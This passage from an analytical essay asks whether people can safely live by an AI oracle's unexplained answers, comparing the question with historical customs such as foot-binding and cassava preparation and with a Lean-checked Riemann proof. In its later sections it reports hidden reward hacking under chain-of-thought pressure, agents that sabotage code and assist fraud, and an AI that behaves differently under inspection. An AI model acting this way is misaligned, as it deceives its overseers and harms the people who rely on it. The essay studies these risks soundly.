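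Bali is therefore good evidence for Chesterton's rule but not for keeping customs that nobody can explain. Maize is the better example of such a custom, since even an attentive visitor could not have learned about niacin from the people who used lime.

### The end of foot-binding

The maize and Bali cases are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often dropping a custom does harm. Dropping some old customs has brought clear benefits.

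For most of the past thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. When a girl was about six, her family bent her smaller toes under the sole and kept the foot tightly wrapped for years, which often broke the bones. Families did this largely because they believed no respectable man would marry a woman with natural feet. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues that they were trapped, because a family that stopped alone would hurt its daughter's chances of marrying. From the late nineteenth century, reformers persuaded families to join societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so girls in these families could expect to find husbands.

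Foot-binding declined quickly once change began. In Ding county, south-west of Beijing, the sociologist Sidney Gamble found that 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of those born after 1919 did.

Foot-binding may also have had an economic use. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly village women and concluded that it kept young girls sitting at home, where they spun and wove for their families. If Bossen and Gates are right, families gave up the custom partly because factory cloth had made the girls' work less valuable, which would help explain why families lost so little by stopping.

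The benefit of ending foot-binding is well established. Anyone could see that binding was painful and made walking difficult. In the 1990s Steven Cummings and colleagues examined 193 women aged 70 or over in Beijing. Among those over 80, 38% of women with bound feet had fallen in the previous year, compared with 19% of women with normal feet. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but damaged feet are an obvious reason to fall. There was also evidence before the custom ended that women could do without it. Most women among the Hakka, a Chinese group with its own dialect and customs, had never bound their feet, and they farmed, married and raised children.

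### What made the losses large

| | Maize without lime | Continuous rice in Bali | End of foot-binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm appeared | Months on a poor diet | About two years, on Lansing's account | No comparable harm known |
| What people could measure | Illness, but not its cause | Every harvest | Pain, walking and marriages |
| How the change spread | Gradually, over centuries | By government order, within a decade | Through groups of families, then generally |
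| Who still followed the old way | Cooks across the Atlantic | Few farmers, but many remembered it | Older women, and families who had not yet stopped |

Dropping a practice did the most damage when people were slow to notice the harm. Europeans lived with pellagra for about two centuries before anyone ran a convincing experiment on its cause. The cause was hard to identify because the disease took months to develop, came and went with the seasons, and struck people who were also deprived in many other ways. Balinese farmers saw the size of their rice harvest every few months, so they could tell fairly quickly that something was wrong.

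Nobody in Italy could easily compare families who used lime with families who did not, because the people who used it lived on another continent. A few Mexican households in a Lombard village might have given doctors a valuable clue. People in the American South had such a clue at home, since some of them still made hominy, which is maize soaked in alkali. But by the 1930s they were eating about seven times as much cornmeal as hominy grits, and not all grits were made in the traditional way.

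In Bali, the government switched most of the south to continuous planting at once, which left few valleys on the old schedule for comparison. A smaller trial would have had to cover whole subaks (farmers' irrigation associations) to show the effects of continuous planting. Families also had to give up foot-binding in groups, but each group needed only enough families for their children to marry one another.

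The Balinese recovered by restoring their old schedule, which they could do quickly because many farmers remembered it and the temples had never stopped holding their ceremonies. The bank that had backed the new irrigation scheme later accepted that coordinated planting had been important. Farmers kept some of the new rice and have since improved on the old methods. Mongabay's *Bali rice experiment cuts greenhouse gas emissions and increases yields* (2023) describes a trial in Tabanan in which farmers changed how they irrigated, used less water and got higher yields.

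The American South recovered without bringing back lime. In the 1920s Goldberger found that brewer's yeast, which was cheap, prevented and cured pellagra, though he did not know why it worked. In 1937 the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem showed that niacin cured the equivalent disease in dogs, and doctors soon used it to treat people. Between 1942 and 1949, 28 states passed laws requiring producers to enrich foods such as bread and flour, and six Southern states covered cornmeal and grits as well. Clay and colleagues estimate that in the worst-affected counties of the Carolinas, death rates fell by about 15% after the discovery and by about 10% after the laws. By the 1950s pellagra had nearly disappeared.

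Unlike teaching people to cook with lime, enrichment did not require families to do anything new. Most people who ate the enriched cornmeal probably knew no more about niacin than Mexican cooks had. But chemists could now measure how much niacin was in the meal, and millers could put it back if a new machine took it out.

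## The case that people could live safely by an AI oracle's answers

Enriched cornmeal protected people who had never heard of niacin, because chemists knew what was in it. Someone optimistic about AI could hope for the same from an oracle's unexplained answers. The argument from continuity gives a reason for this hope:

1. People have always depended on know-how that they did not understand.
2. They flourished all the same.
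3. What kept them safe was that their sources were reliable, not that they understood what those sources told them.
4. People can test how reliable an AI's answers are.
5. People could therefore depend safely on an AI that had done well in such tests.

Several writers defend parts of this argument, though not always with AI in mind.

### Why it can be reasonable to trust a reliable source

The philosopher Neil Levy defends deference to custom. He thinks people learn well from experience when the results come quickly, as when drivers learn to avoid potholes, but badly when an effect is slow and uncertain. For decades people denied that smoking caused cancer, partly because they knew of heavy smokers who had lived to old age. Scientists needed statistics to find the link, but Levy thinks cultural evolution can often pick out such faint patterns without statistics.

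He sees no harm in tinkering with a technique that one person could have invented, but he writes that "deference to custom is the appropriate attitude" toward one that took many people many generations to develop.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI oracle. A medical AI trained on the records of 50 million patients might detect a slow, rare side effect that no doctor would notice in a lifetime of practice. A patient who ignored its warning because she felt well would be making the same mistake as a smoker who keeps smoking because he feels well.

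Some of Levy's examples, such as the Yandruwandha's nardoo and the Naskapi's cracked bones, are weaker than he suggests. A larger problem is that his argument justifies deferring only to a source that has actually picked out good practices, unlike the doctors who bled trusting patients for centuries.

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. A nurse who reads a thermometer can know that a child has a fever without knowing how the sensor works. By the same standard, someone could know things by asking a reliable oracle.

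Critics of reliabilism object that the nurse also needs some reason to think the thermometer is accurate. If she had picked it at random from a box of mostly broken ones, she might still get a true reading, but it would be rash to base a dose of medicine on it. In practice the hospital has checked its thermometers against a standard. For the argument from continuity, this objection means that an oracle must be reliable and its users must also have evidence that it is.

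*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser 2026) points to a precedent in physics, where researchers had long worked with Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer from many random trials, even when nobody could follow the calculation in practice. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used the term "epistemic opacity" for cases in which people can't follow, in a reasonable time, the steps from an input to a useful output. He realised that people could learn from neural networks too, even though the networks are inscrutable.

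Rulers have a similar problem, because they can't observe a whole population and have to rely on officials whose work they can't fully observe. Since the eighteenth century, states have built censuses, standard weights and measures, and public records to deal with this. These are a closer precedent for a tested oracle than cassava bread is, because people set them up partly to check things they couldn't see for themselves.

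Schliesser thinks that an AI's answer is fragile if nobody can follow the steps behind it, and that at the frontier of research somebody very skilled has to check it. He expects checking to become harder and more expensive as AI uses up the easy problems. In his version of dependence, therefore, most people rely on answers they don't understand while some experts remain able to question them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) treat AI as a cultural and social technology, but they also expect it to bring changes "unprecedented in human cultural history". The label alone therefore does not show that experience with earlier cultural technologies is a good guide to AI.

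### Tests that tradition did not offer

Supporters can argue that an oracle's users would be better off than people who follow a tradition, because they could test what it tells them. Suppose an oracle tells Tukanoan women that adding a certain leaf to their cassava dough will make it safe in two hours instead of two days. Henrich's imaginary mother had only her family's health and the taste of the bread to go by. Even if nobody knew how the leaf worked, a chemist could measure the cyanide in both kinds of bread within a week, and a few households could then try the new bread before anyone else did.

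People could also test the oracle on questions whose answers they can check. If it makes no mistakes on 300 questions chosen at random, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a system that was wrong 1% of the time would answer all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Few people have had evidence this good for their grandmothers' remedies. Still, the result applies only to questions like the ones in the test, and even a 1% error rate would mean about 10,000 wrong answers if a million people each asked a different question.

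People can also question an oracle. Many Fijian women could not say why shark was taboo in pregnancy, and their elders may not have known either. An oracle can offer a reason and predict what would happen if a step changed, and its users can check the prediction. This could give them some of the knowledge that followers of an opaque tradition lack.

The reason might be wrong, though, and wrong reasons can be hard to give up, as they were for some people in the wheel experiments. It would help if an oracle could rate its own confidence, but the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Schliesser quotes, complained in early 2026 that AI tools did this badly.

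Users can also put the same question to several systems, which helps more when the systems reach their answers in different ways. Suppose two systems each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of questions, and only about 1.2% of those shared answers will be wrong. But if both have learned the same mistakes from the same data, they will always agree and still be wrong 10% of the time.

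### The Riemann hypothesis as a checked answer

In mathematics people can go further and have a computer check every step of an answer. The best example would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of a certain function, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros are the points where the function equals zero, and they determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

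On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof as correct. They had confirmed four things:

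- The library's formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that formal statement.
- Several separate checking programs accept every step of the proof.

Other mathematicians ran the checks on their own computers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the same program checked the proof at MIT in less than half an hour.

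The mathematicians used several checkers because a checker can have bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He still wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof if the standard rules of set theory are sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

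Even with the best possible check of the proof, people still had to understand the question to judge whether the formal statement matched what they meant. A computer can show that a proof establishes a statement, but if this statement had left out a condition, flawless code could have proved something else. Experts had examined the statement carefully before the proof appeared.

### How far mathematicians understand the proof

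The check shows that the proof is correct, but not that anyone understands it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that no one has read all the code and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary mathematical language, which would run to 60,000 pages according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

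Mathematicians do know the outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. Most of the difficulty is in using number theory to put an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push a sum past its limit, so there can be none there, and the function's symmetry about the line rules out zeros to the left as well.

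Filling in this outline is much harder. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from 13 other statements, which it does not prove, and it relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. A shortened proof of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and also passed his checks. It is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original, which suggests that much of the original was unnecessary.

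The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, wrote on 4 December that the path to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas from the proof, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Tao had argued before the announcement that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he said that a result should eventually get "its right proof rather than its first proof".

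Mathematicians can use the result without understanding Alpöge's code. Over the past century they have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition. They know the hypothesis is true as surely as they know almost anything, although they can't yet explain why. This is the clearest case so far of people safely relying on an answer they don't understand.

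Few of the answers that people need to stay alive can be checked this way. A proof checker needs a precise statement and agreed axioms. Whether a way of preparing cassava is safe depends on facts about roots and human bodies, which Lean cannot supply. For such questions people have to rely on measurements and trials, which take time and can miss problems.

### When people learn what a machine discovered

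People can sometimes learn the idea behind a machine's answer and pass it on like any other skill, so they don't always have to choose between obeying the answer and ignoring it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026, preprint 2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people recruited online.

Participants made ten moves through a network of linked nodes, where each link added or subtracted points from their score. The tempting strategy was to avoid losses and collect 200 points a move, for at most 2,000. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400, for as much as 2,650 (7 × 400 − 3 × 50). People dislike losses, so few were likely to find the best strategy.

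The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three first-generation players were AI programs that had practised on 1,000 networks and found the best strategy in about five minutes. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched and repeated that player's moves, then played on their own. Nobody saw the same network twice, so memorising a solution didn't help.

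In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it directly or indirectly from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the first people to choose a teacher chose a machine. The machines were present only at the start, but the strategy was still in use in the last generation in nine of the 15 populations and had died out in the other six.

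The benefit shrank as the strategy passed from person to person. In the generation that learned directly from machines, people in the populations with machines scored about 405 points more than people in the populations without them. By the last generation, the gap was only about 229 points. In each generation after the first, roughly 30 to 50% of people in the populations with machines wrote that the way to win was to accept losses. The rest either hadn't learned the strategy or didn't put it into words, so some may have been following it without knowing why it worked.

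Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can have a lasting effect on human culture under three conditions: people would be unlikely to make the discovery themselves, they can learn it and teach it to others, and they can see that it works better. In their pilot studies, they struggled to find a task that met both of the first two conditions. People discovered simple strategies without help but could not pass on those that required long, exact sequences of moves. In simulations, good strategies also failed to spread when they were hard to teach or luck obscured how well they worked.

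The third condition was easy to meet in the experiment, because participants saw exact scores. It would be much harder to meet with a diet whose effects took 15 years to appear.

Expert players have learned from machines too. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that people became better at the board game Go after the AI system AlphaGo beat a world champion. They also describe a study in which researchers extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, an AI that had taught itself chess. After seeing only a few examples, grandmasters could apply some of the concepts to other positions. The study also suggests that researchers could find ideas worth teaching by testing whether one AI can learn them from another.

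In all these cases people gained a skill they could use without the machine. A grandmaster who has learned a new plan can try it in a different position, notice when it fails and explain it to a pupil. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can absorb some of what machines discover, but not that people can live safely by answers they never learn to understand. For that, a better example from the same paper is AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use its predictions but have not gained any new intuition about how proteins fold.

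### What the argument rests on

The two premises about history are less important to the argument than they seem. They serve mainly as evidence that a reliable source is enough to keep people safe. If that is true, and people can test whether an AI is reliable, then they can depend on a well-tested AI whatever their ancestors did. If either claim is false, the argument fails, however many villages thrived by following their traditions.

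The record supports the claim that people have depended on know-how they did not fully understand, though some, like the Balinese farmers, understood more than outsiders assumed. Many societies that relied on such know-how flourished, but many of their members did not, such as the Fore women who died of kuru.

The evidence is mixed on whether people can safely rely on a source they don't understand, provided it is reliable. Barm and well-made cassava bread worked for people who could not explain why. The Royal Navy's juice ration also worked against scurvy until the navy switched from lemons to limes. People are safe only while the source stays reliable, so somebody has to be able to tell when it no longer is.

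Experiments provide the best historical support for the claim that people can test an AI. People could safely use Lind's citrus fruit and Goldberger's yeast before anyone could explain why they worked, because someone had compared people who took them with people who did not. Hardly any of the traditions that people cite in favour of trusting an oracle had been tested this way when their followers came to depend on them.

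## How AI answers differ from traditions tested over generations

A new answer from an AI oracle may not deserve the same trust as a tradition, even if people have lived safely by traditions they could not explain. Suppose again that an oracle tells Tukanoan women to add a certain leaf to their cassava dough instead of letting it stand for two days. The new recipe would be no more mysterious to them than the old one, but it would differ in seven ways that affect how much they should rely on it.

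### Years of use and deliberate trials

Tukanoan families have eaten bread made the old way through droughts, illnesses and pregnancies, but nobody has eaten the new bread. If the leaf fails only when drought makes the roots more toxic, the first families to use it may see nothing wrong for years. This concern applies only to new answers. An oracle that recommends oranges for scurvy is repeating advice people have already tested.

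Deliberate trials can replace much of this experience. Suppose the leaf causes a previously unknown illness in one person in 1,000 each year. A village of 100 people would wait an average of ten years for a case, while a one-year trial with 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Researchers could also test whether the leaf still worked on cassava grown with too little water, and compare people who ate the new bread with people who ate the old.

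But even a million volunteers would not make a slow illness appear any sooner. Chemists could measure the cyanide in the bread straight away, but only because they already know that cyanide is the danger. Long use is better evidence than a short trial that a custom does not cause a slow harm nobody suspects, although a custom's survival is mainly evidence that it does not destroy the whole group.

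### What training rewards

People have kept traditions partly because of what those traditions did for them, whereas developers train AI models to get high scores. Some scores come from automatic tests, and others from people who compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest studying this use of human preferences as cultural selection acting on AI. A person may prefer an answer because it is clear and confident, and may never learn whether it helped anyone.

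People also keep traditional remedies that only seem to work. But few people would keep using a remedy that killed most patients, whereas AI training usually scores an answer before anyone has acted on it.

Training can also hide a fault instead of removing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as code that passes a test without doing the job. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which this written reasoning affected the model's score (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The use of terms associated with cheating fell by 61% during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

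If cheating rose as much as its signs did, then for every 100 cases at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A developer relying on the written reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about the same, so the pressure probably caused the fall in mentions. Similarly, a village that scolded women for admitting they had used their dough early might hear fewer admissions without getting safer bread.

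Anthropic has accidentally put similar pressure on its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), more than once, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

Developers can choose what to reward in an AI model, which nobody could do for a tradition. For example, they could reward a medical model when patients recover rather than when doctors like its advice. They can also study what training does to a model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

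*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is progress as long as the tests detect undisclosed cheating. Rewarding good results remains hardest where harm is slow to appear, because developers can't wait 15 years for each score.

### When everyone asks the same few models

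When a village's custom fails, it can often copy a neighbour that does things differently, as the Polar Inuit did when they took up kayaks again. If everybody takes advice from the same few AI models, every village may make the same mistake at once, leaving no neighbour to copy.

Suppose 100 villages each follow their own custom, and each custom has a 10% chance of failing in a drought, independently of the others. On average ten villages fail, and the other 90 can feed them and show them what to do. Now suppose all 100 follow the same recipe from an AI, which has only a 5% chance of failing. The average number of failures falls to five, but either every village fails or none does. Each village lowers its own risk by switching to the AI's recipe, but together they create a 5% chance that all of them fail and none can help the others.

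*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising a problem of this kind in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

How many independent opinions a group of models provides depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ. It is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if they always err together. A group of *N* models is worth roughly this many independent ones:

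*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Asking several copies of one AI model adds little to asking one, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies had an error correlation of about 0.68, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and attributes the correlation to training on human preferences. In a test reported in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two AI agents built on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their tasks. Both failed the same task 36.3% of the time, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Using models from different companies weakened the correlation but did not remove it.

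*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared models that had to pick the better of two answers. Six leading models, from more than one company, were right 89% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so their six votes were equivalent to only about 1.9 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that total above about 2.3 (1/0.44). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. One model of each kind would therefore provide about as many independent votes as all six leading models, though the open-weight models were less accurate.

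AI systems also share errors in medicine and law. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven systems assessed 32 unusual cases from real patients. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems picked the same wrong option. A patient who consulted several of them could hear the same mistake repeatedly and feel reassured. Because the cases were unusual, these figures don't show how often the systems are wrong about ordinary patients.

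*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer about 99% of the time.

The size of the problem is uncertain. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The study measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which can make forecasters look more alike than they are. Two people who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no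 correlation (0.12) between Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 62 tasks, although the weaker models it tested averaged 0.90 with one another.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions researchers compare. This is a good reason not to rely on any single figure, but several studies with different methods found that models from different companies often don't make independent mistakes. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

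People could keep some variety on purpose. *Monoculture Robust Learning* reports that many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, but that ordinary training often fails to produce them unless developers try to. Buyers would have to test models for shared errors, because *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that a different maker or design is only weak evidence that models fail independently. Some villages could also keep the old recipe, which would give people something to compare against even if the models shared the same errors.

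Traditional communities were not fully independent either. Neighbours copied one another, and bloodletting seemed sensible to people on several continents.

### Answers that change before harm appears

When a recipe stays the same for a century, people have that long to notice its effects. An AI system's answers can change with each new version, and *ClinEdge* reports that the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates. Suppose an AI system revises its cassava recipe every two years, and one of the recipes causes an illness that takes 15 years to appear. By then people will have used seven or eight recipes, and doctors will struggle to work out which one caused it.

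Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about culture in general in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Societies slowly learn to resist harmful novelties, such as spam and addictive games, but AI could produce new ones faster than people learn to resist them. Guilbeault and colleagues expect AI to make cultural change harder to predict, because the tools researchers use to measure culture now also help shape it.

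Fast change can also correct mistakes sooner. The Royal Navy issued lime juice for decades although it was nearly useless against scurvy, while the maker of an AI system could change the recipe it gives every user in a day. This helps when a bad answer makes people ill the same evening. When harm appears slowly, people would do better to keep an answer fixed for years, unless they find something wrong with it, and to record who followed which version. A computer system could easily keep such records, whereas no Tukanoan village had a list of the women who had shortened the wait when preparing manioc.

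### Advisers who eat the food

Elders usually eat the foods they recommend, which gives them a reason to be careful, since they may be among the first to suffer if a food is harmful. An AI model that recommends a food does not face this risk.

Advisers who share the risk of following their advice tend to be sincere, but they can still be wrong. Fore women who took their daughters to funeral meals died of kuru themselves, and many of the Chinese mothers who bound their daughters' feet had bound feet. People who uphold a custom also don't always share its burdens. For example, Mijikenda men could eat the eggs and meat that were taboo for women and children.

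People already rely on many experts who don't share their risks, such as surgeons, who don't undergo the operations they recommend. Societies make up for this with licences, inspections and lawsuits, and they could apply the same measures to companies that sell AI advice. But a court can make a company pay only for harm that someone has traced to it, and if the harm takes 15 years to appear, the company may no longer exist.

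### Could culture lose its link to human welfare?

Customs have shared the fate of their followers too, because a custom could last only while people practised it. Kulveit and colleagues build an argument on this:

1. Useful customs tended to spread because the communities that kept them did well.
2. Customs that ruined a community usually disappeared with it, which limited the harm they could do.
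3. AI systems may increasingly create, choose and pass on culture, eventually with little human involvement.
4. A harmful idea could then keep spreading however badly it treated people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and taxes. It warns that if people lost influence over the economy, the state or culture, their influence over the other two could shrink faster, until they could no longer get it back.

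In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) uses the title phrase to mean that AI gradually takes over how communities produce, select, pass on and argue about their culture, until that culture no longer serves them and they can't tell. AI could replace people as artists and writers, as editors who decide what others see, and as the friends and advisers who help others work out what they value. Sahoo thinks this is more dangerous than losing jobs or political power, because people notice those losses, but a change in what they want can feel like their own choice.

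Testing over generations only partly protected people from harmful customs. A custom can do great harm without destroying the group that keeps it, as foot-binding did. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call this protection "far from perfect". People would therefore lose less protection than the argument may at first suggest, though they would lose a limit on the very worst customs.

The premise about the future is harder to judge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Even with rapid progress, ideas could spread without any human support only if AI systems had computers and electricity that did not depend on people being willing and able to provide them.

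Both papers use the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The case suggests that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through published text. But people wrote that text, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour.

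Sahoo's premise that people cannot see cultural harm from the inside is too strong. Members of small traditional societies told ethnographers that some of their own customs disgusted them, and Chinese reformers turned against foot-binding in a society that had long admired it. People can also count deaths and illnesses whatever their culture has taught them to want. The premise is also hard to test, because its supporters can treat a person's contentment as a sign that AI has already changed what she wants.

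To detect the problem, Sahoo proposes an index of how much people still make, choose and share their own culture, and how varied that culture is. The index could show whether machines were taking over, but not whether people were worse off. For example, the Fore made, chose and shared their funeral customs without machines, but those customs killed many of them. Sahoo also offers proofs that the proposed safeguards would work, but describes them as "not empirical claims". One proves only that a new kind of AI cannot cause cultural harm while regulators keep it off the market.

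### Whose aims an answer serves

A custom such as a cassava recipe has no aims, though the people who enforce it may, and it will not change when someone inspects it. A designed system such as an AI might behave differently under inspection, and its answers may serve its maker, for example by recommending a leaf that the maker sells. Han and colleagues point out that AI agents may act together because one company owns them or because they represent an interest group.

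A system may also pursue results that nobody asked for. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data while working as autonomous agents. These case studies show that this can happen, but not how often.

An AI system can be harder to test than a traditional cassava recipe because, unlike a recipe, it may have aims. A system with an aim other than answering truthfully could answer honestly when people could detect a lie and mislead them when they couldn't. Its correct answers to checkable questions are therefore weaker evidence that its answers to uncheckable questions are true.

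But an aim can also be useful. When drought makes the roots more toxic, a system designed to protect health could warn everyone to soak them for longer, whereas a custom can't adjust itself. Users can also rely on checks that work whatever the system's aims are. A chemist's measurement of the cyanide in a loaf does not depend on why the oracle recommended the recipe, and a sound proof checker would have rejected a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis whatever the aim behind it.

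### Keeping the skill

Tukanoan women can follow every step of their bread recipe without help, even if they can't explain the two-day wait. If they instead asked an AI each morning how to treat that day's roots, they would have neither the explanation nor the recipe. A power cut or a price rise could then leave them all without safe bread at once. By contrast, the Balinese could return quickly to their old planting schedule because many farmers still remembered it.

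Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in some skills before machines can do the same work. A student who thinks AI will soon do a job has less reason to spend six years learning it, and employers have less reason to train her. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

People can avoid this when the answer is something they can write down and practise. If the leaf recipe works, women could learn it once and teach it to their daughters. They can't do this when every case needs a new answer, such as a drug dose that a system works out from thousands of measurements of one patient. A hospital could still have some of its doctors regularly choose doses by an older method, so that it could go back to that method if necessary. Individuals don't need to keep every skill themselves, as long as enough other people do. Most people who buy soap, for example,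 could not make it.

### Four kinds of advice compared

The seven differences matter much more for some answers than for others. The table compares a long-established food tradition with three kinds of AI answer: a formally checked proof, a recommended new treatment for a common illness, and a recommended national policy, such as a new planting schedule for rice. The ratings are judgements of how well protected people are on each point if they take reasonable precautions.

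The policy is the hardest of these AI answers to test, largely because a country can't follow two national policies at once and compare them. If harvests fall, officials may blame the weather. If they try the policy in one district first, they may miss effects that appear only when everyone adopts it. The proof is the easiest to check, but a proof can settle only a question that people can state exactly.

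| | Food tradition | Formally checked proof | Medical recommendation | Policy recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Partial: long use, but rarely a comparison | Strong: programs check every step | Partial: trials can miss slow harms | Weak: few fair comparisons |
| What was selected | Partial: real benefits, but also apparent ones | Strong: only valid steps pass | Partial: developers can reward recovery | Weak: approval comes long before results |
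| Number of sources | Partial: neighbours may differ, but also copy | Strong: several separate checkers | Partial: other doctors remain, but models share errors | Weak: one policy for everyone |
| Pace | Strong, while conditions stay the same | Strong: a proved theorem stays proved | Partial: doctors can keep a treatment fixed and record its effects | Weak: later policies blur the results |
| Shared fate | Partial: elders usually follow it, but may exempt themselves | Not needed: the check does not rely on anyone's care | Weak: mainly licences and lawsuits | Partial: officials live under it, but may suffer less |
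| Aims | Partial: the custom has none, but its enforcers may | Strong: no aim can make a false step valid | Partial: independent trials can expose bias | Weak: bias is hard to tell from honest judgement |
| Retained skill | Strong: followers can do it themselves | Partial: people can repeat the check, but not yet explain the proof | Partial: doctors can give the treatment, but may not be able to improve it | Partial: officials can carry it out, but may not be able to revise it |
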